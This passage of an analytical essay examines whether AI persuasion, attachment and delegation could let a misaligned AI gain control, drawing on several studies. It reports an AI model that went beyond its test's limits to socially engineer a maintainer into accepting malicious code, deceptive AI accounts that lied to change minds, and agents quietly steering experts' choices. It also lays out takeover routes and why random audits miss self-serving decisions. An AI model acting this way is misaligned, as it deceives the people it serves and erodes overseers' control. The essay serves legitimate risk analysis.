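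Timing also matters because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterward, while a hidden argument could be weeks old by the final survey, and persuasion fades. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to how much of the gap comes from fading.

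Hidden influence worked much better when the conversation was already about the right subject, so secrecy itself does not seem to be the main weakness. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present it favourably to half of them. That shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. When the conversation is about something else, the persuader has to wait for an opening or force one, which people may notice.

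Some users noticed even this restrained version. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they used it about as much as the control group did. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, and that outside auditors could detect a stronger campaign by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. This conclusion applies best to politics. A determined company could also train a model to persuade, instead of only instructing it to. A machine whose keeper works with it every day on its safety restrictions would have a chance to persuade that person in almost every conversation, though colleagues who read the transcripts might notice.

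### What short conversations leave out

Linch, who works at the research organisation Forethought, largely agrees with Tadepalli about today's systems but is much more worried about future ones. In October 2026 Linch ranked AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined to include deception and building relationships, somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader. In December Linch kept that ranking for the real world but placed AI between professionals and the best humans in the laboratory. One reason for the lower real-world ranking is that AI has spread no faster in sales, marketing and similar industries than in other office work. If AI could already do much of their work at a professional level, those industries should have adopted it as eagerly as software developers did.

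Superhuman persuasion, in Linch's sense, means outdoing the best politicians and diplomats, who often spend years building alliances, earning loyalty and leading movements. A 14-minute chat is too short to test any of this. So neither a small effect on opinions nor a win over a debater shows how good an AI would be at building a movement.

Laboratory tests may also miss how persuasive an AI can be when it is willing to lie. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated the model's arguments above those of about 78% of human users. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, it ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing minds. Its accounts lied freely, and one claimed to be a rape victim. Linch finds this unethical study more realistic because of the lying,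 since anyone using AI to seize power would lie too. The study is the best evidence of strong AI persuasion outside a laboratory. But people go to that forum to hear opposing views, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

Some jobs also require people to listen. The AI Security Institute describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the test allowed and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers have to read requests from strangers as part of their job. Recruiters likewise have to read applications, and state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities for people applying for remote IT jobs. Tadepalli's obstacle therefore protects voters better than it protects staff who control access to something and have to listen as part of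 their job.

Linch wrote most of the December article before METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. In a revision included in the article, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, and leans towards making a pause in AI development the higher priority. On this view, an AI that can do research by itself may come first and build its social skills afterwards.

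### Attachment

In the AI Security Institute study *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship.

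In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Participants grew more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Moderate warmth created the most attachment, because too much put people off. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social wellbeing.

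For persuasion, the most relevant measure is reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice. Warmth raised it by only 2.7 points, while people who discussed personal and emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed politics, and this gap widened over the month. The study shows that some of the conditions for influence grow with repeated contact, whereas the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades. It does not show how much influence a trusted companion would have, because nobody tried to use participants' attachment to change their minds.

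Users' attachment to an AI model has affected at least one company's decision. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they thought of GPT-4o as a friend and others because they preferred its style or had built their work around it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep them happy, and within days it restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protest delayed the removal by about six months. This is far from control, and there is no sign that the model tried to bring it about. But it shows that people may defend a system they have come to depend on even if the system doesn't ask them to.

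### Advice from a working partner

People can also come to depend on AI at work, where the evidence of hidden influence is much stronger. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents a study by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, in which 50 professional analysts used the coding agent Claude Code for a statistical analysis. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that each choice of method in the study, published in full as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had two defensible options, such as measuring yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A random draw decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this.

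The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by chance. So if no one deliberately chose against it, the agent determined about 72% of the decisions, since 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86. According to a Chinese report on the study, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), analysts who already had a view were 53 percentage points more likely to change it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. Experience and expertise did not reliably protect them. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

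KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun the study. The agent also had instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. Because both options were reasonable, the analysts lost little by following the agent, and the result does not show that they would have accepted a bad method. But someone who controlled a series of defensible choices could still change a conclusion substantially, particularly if each choice favoured the same answer.

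The UBI chatbot and the coding agent both had hidden instructions, but the chatbot barely influenced people, while the agent determined most of the analysts' choices. The analysts had asked for help with the same questions on which the agent had a position, and the agent did much of the work. Many of them probably had no strong opinion to begin with. Hidden influence is therefore likely to be strongest where people have already delegated a task to the AI, and weakest where the AI has to raise the subject itself.

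People do not always act on advice they trust. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*). Participants considered the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but their decisions were much the same in all three groups. The advisers' effects could have cancelled out if different advisers recommended different things. Still, the result is a reason not to treat trust in a system as proof that it changes behaviour.

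### From individuals to institutions

Step 4 of the argument goes from steering people's choices to control. To gain control, a machine usually needs more than one person's agreement, and it faces rivals who are also trying to persuade people. The people it approaches may have their own AI advisers to check its claims.

Institutions slow influence, but they do not always stop it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Giving patients access to a chatbot shifted their doctors' decisions toward the chatbot's advice, even though it influenced the doctors only through their patients. Spending on medicines fell, spending on tests rose slightly and total spending stayed the same. These changes may well have been good for the patients, but they show that a chatbot's advice can affect decisions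 even when a trained professional has the final say.

A hostile machine could use the same route. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, such a system could work on a person's allies and constituents as well as on the person. An official who rejects its argument might hear it again from a trusted colleague. The post also suggests that rival AI systems may not always be in a position to catch its lies. For example, a rival system can check a public statistic but not what another company's system has done on a private server.

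The protection an institution gives depends on how independently its members decide. Ten committee members who decide separately and must all agree are much harder to win over than one. But if all ten follow the same AI adviser, anyone with a 90% chance of controlling its recommendation has a 90% chance of winning the vote. Anthropic's researchers raise a similar concern about teams that all use one model with the same preferences, because their agreement could look like independent confirmation. Advisers from different developers would help, as long as they don't make the same errors.

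### Control through delegation

A machine might also gain control without persuading or lying to anyone, if people hand over decisions because it decides better than they do. A company might first let a system decide how much stock to order, where mistakes are soon noticed. When that goes well, the company lets it set prices, then choose suppliers and eventually plan investments. Competitors that keep people in charge are slower or make more mistakes, so they do the same. After some years, the staff who used to make these decisions have left or lost the skill, and taking the decisions back would be very expensive.

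The expert study shows why the first steps are attractive. With the agent, 6% of analyses had serious flaws, compared with 55% without it, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. Few analysts worked without the agent, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but such figures would give an employer a good reason to use it. The analysts who used the agent also let it make most of the judgement calls.

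Defenders of delegation can reply that people can delegate decisions and still keep control. Governments let central banks set interest rates, and stay in charge because they can monitor the banks, judge their performance and change their powers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, agrees that delegation works this way, but argues that a superintelligence would undermine this arrangement by understanding its supervisors far better than they understood it. Rost adds that safeguards that now work separately would begin to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to see what the system is doing.

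People can often judge results without understanding the reasoning behind them. A patient who knows little about surgery can still compare surgeons' success rates. This works well for stock orders, where thousands of decisions produce results within weeks, but badly for rare decisions whose results may take years to appear, such as whether to start a war. A good record also cannot rule out that a system will behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise.

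Random checks have a similar weakness. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, ten of which serve its own aims, and reviewers examine 20 at random each day. After ten days, the chance that they have examined at least one of the self-serving decisions is about 87%. If they recognise such a decision only one time in ten, the chance that they have caught any falls to about 18%. Checking more decisions helps, but if every option looks defensible, as in the expert study, reviewers need some other way to see that the choices all lean in the same direction.

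Another reply is that delegation need not put any one system in charge. If different companies give narrow tasks to many different systems, the result could resemble Drexler's collection of services more than a single ruler. That makes a takeover by one machine less likely, but people could still lose control if the systems together ran an economy that nobody knew how to run without them. The reply is also weaker if most of the systems are copies of one model.

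The strongest protection is the ability to take decisions back from an AI system, but this has to remain possible without serious disruption. A hospital that can switch off its scheduling system only by cancelling half its appointments will hesitate to do so, even if it has the legal right. Regular periods of working without the system would keep staff in practice and show how much disruption switching it off would cause. Competition makes such periods hard to maintain, because a company that skips them saves money every year until it has to work without the system.

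Delegating work to a machine can also give it a chance to persuade, because it gains willing listeners, which political campaigns struggle to find. Managers deciding whether to take a task away from a system may ask that same system for the performance figures, and perhaps for its recommendation. Their judgment would be more independent if someone else collected the figures and they wrote down their own view before consulting the system.
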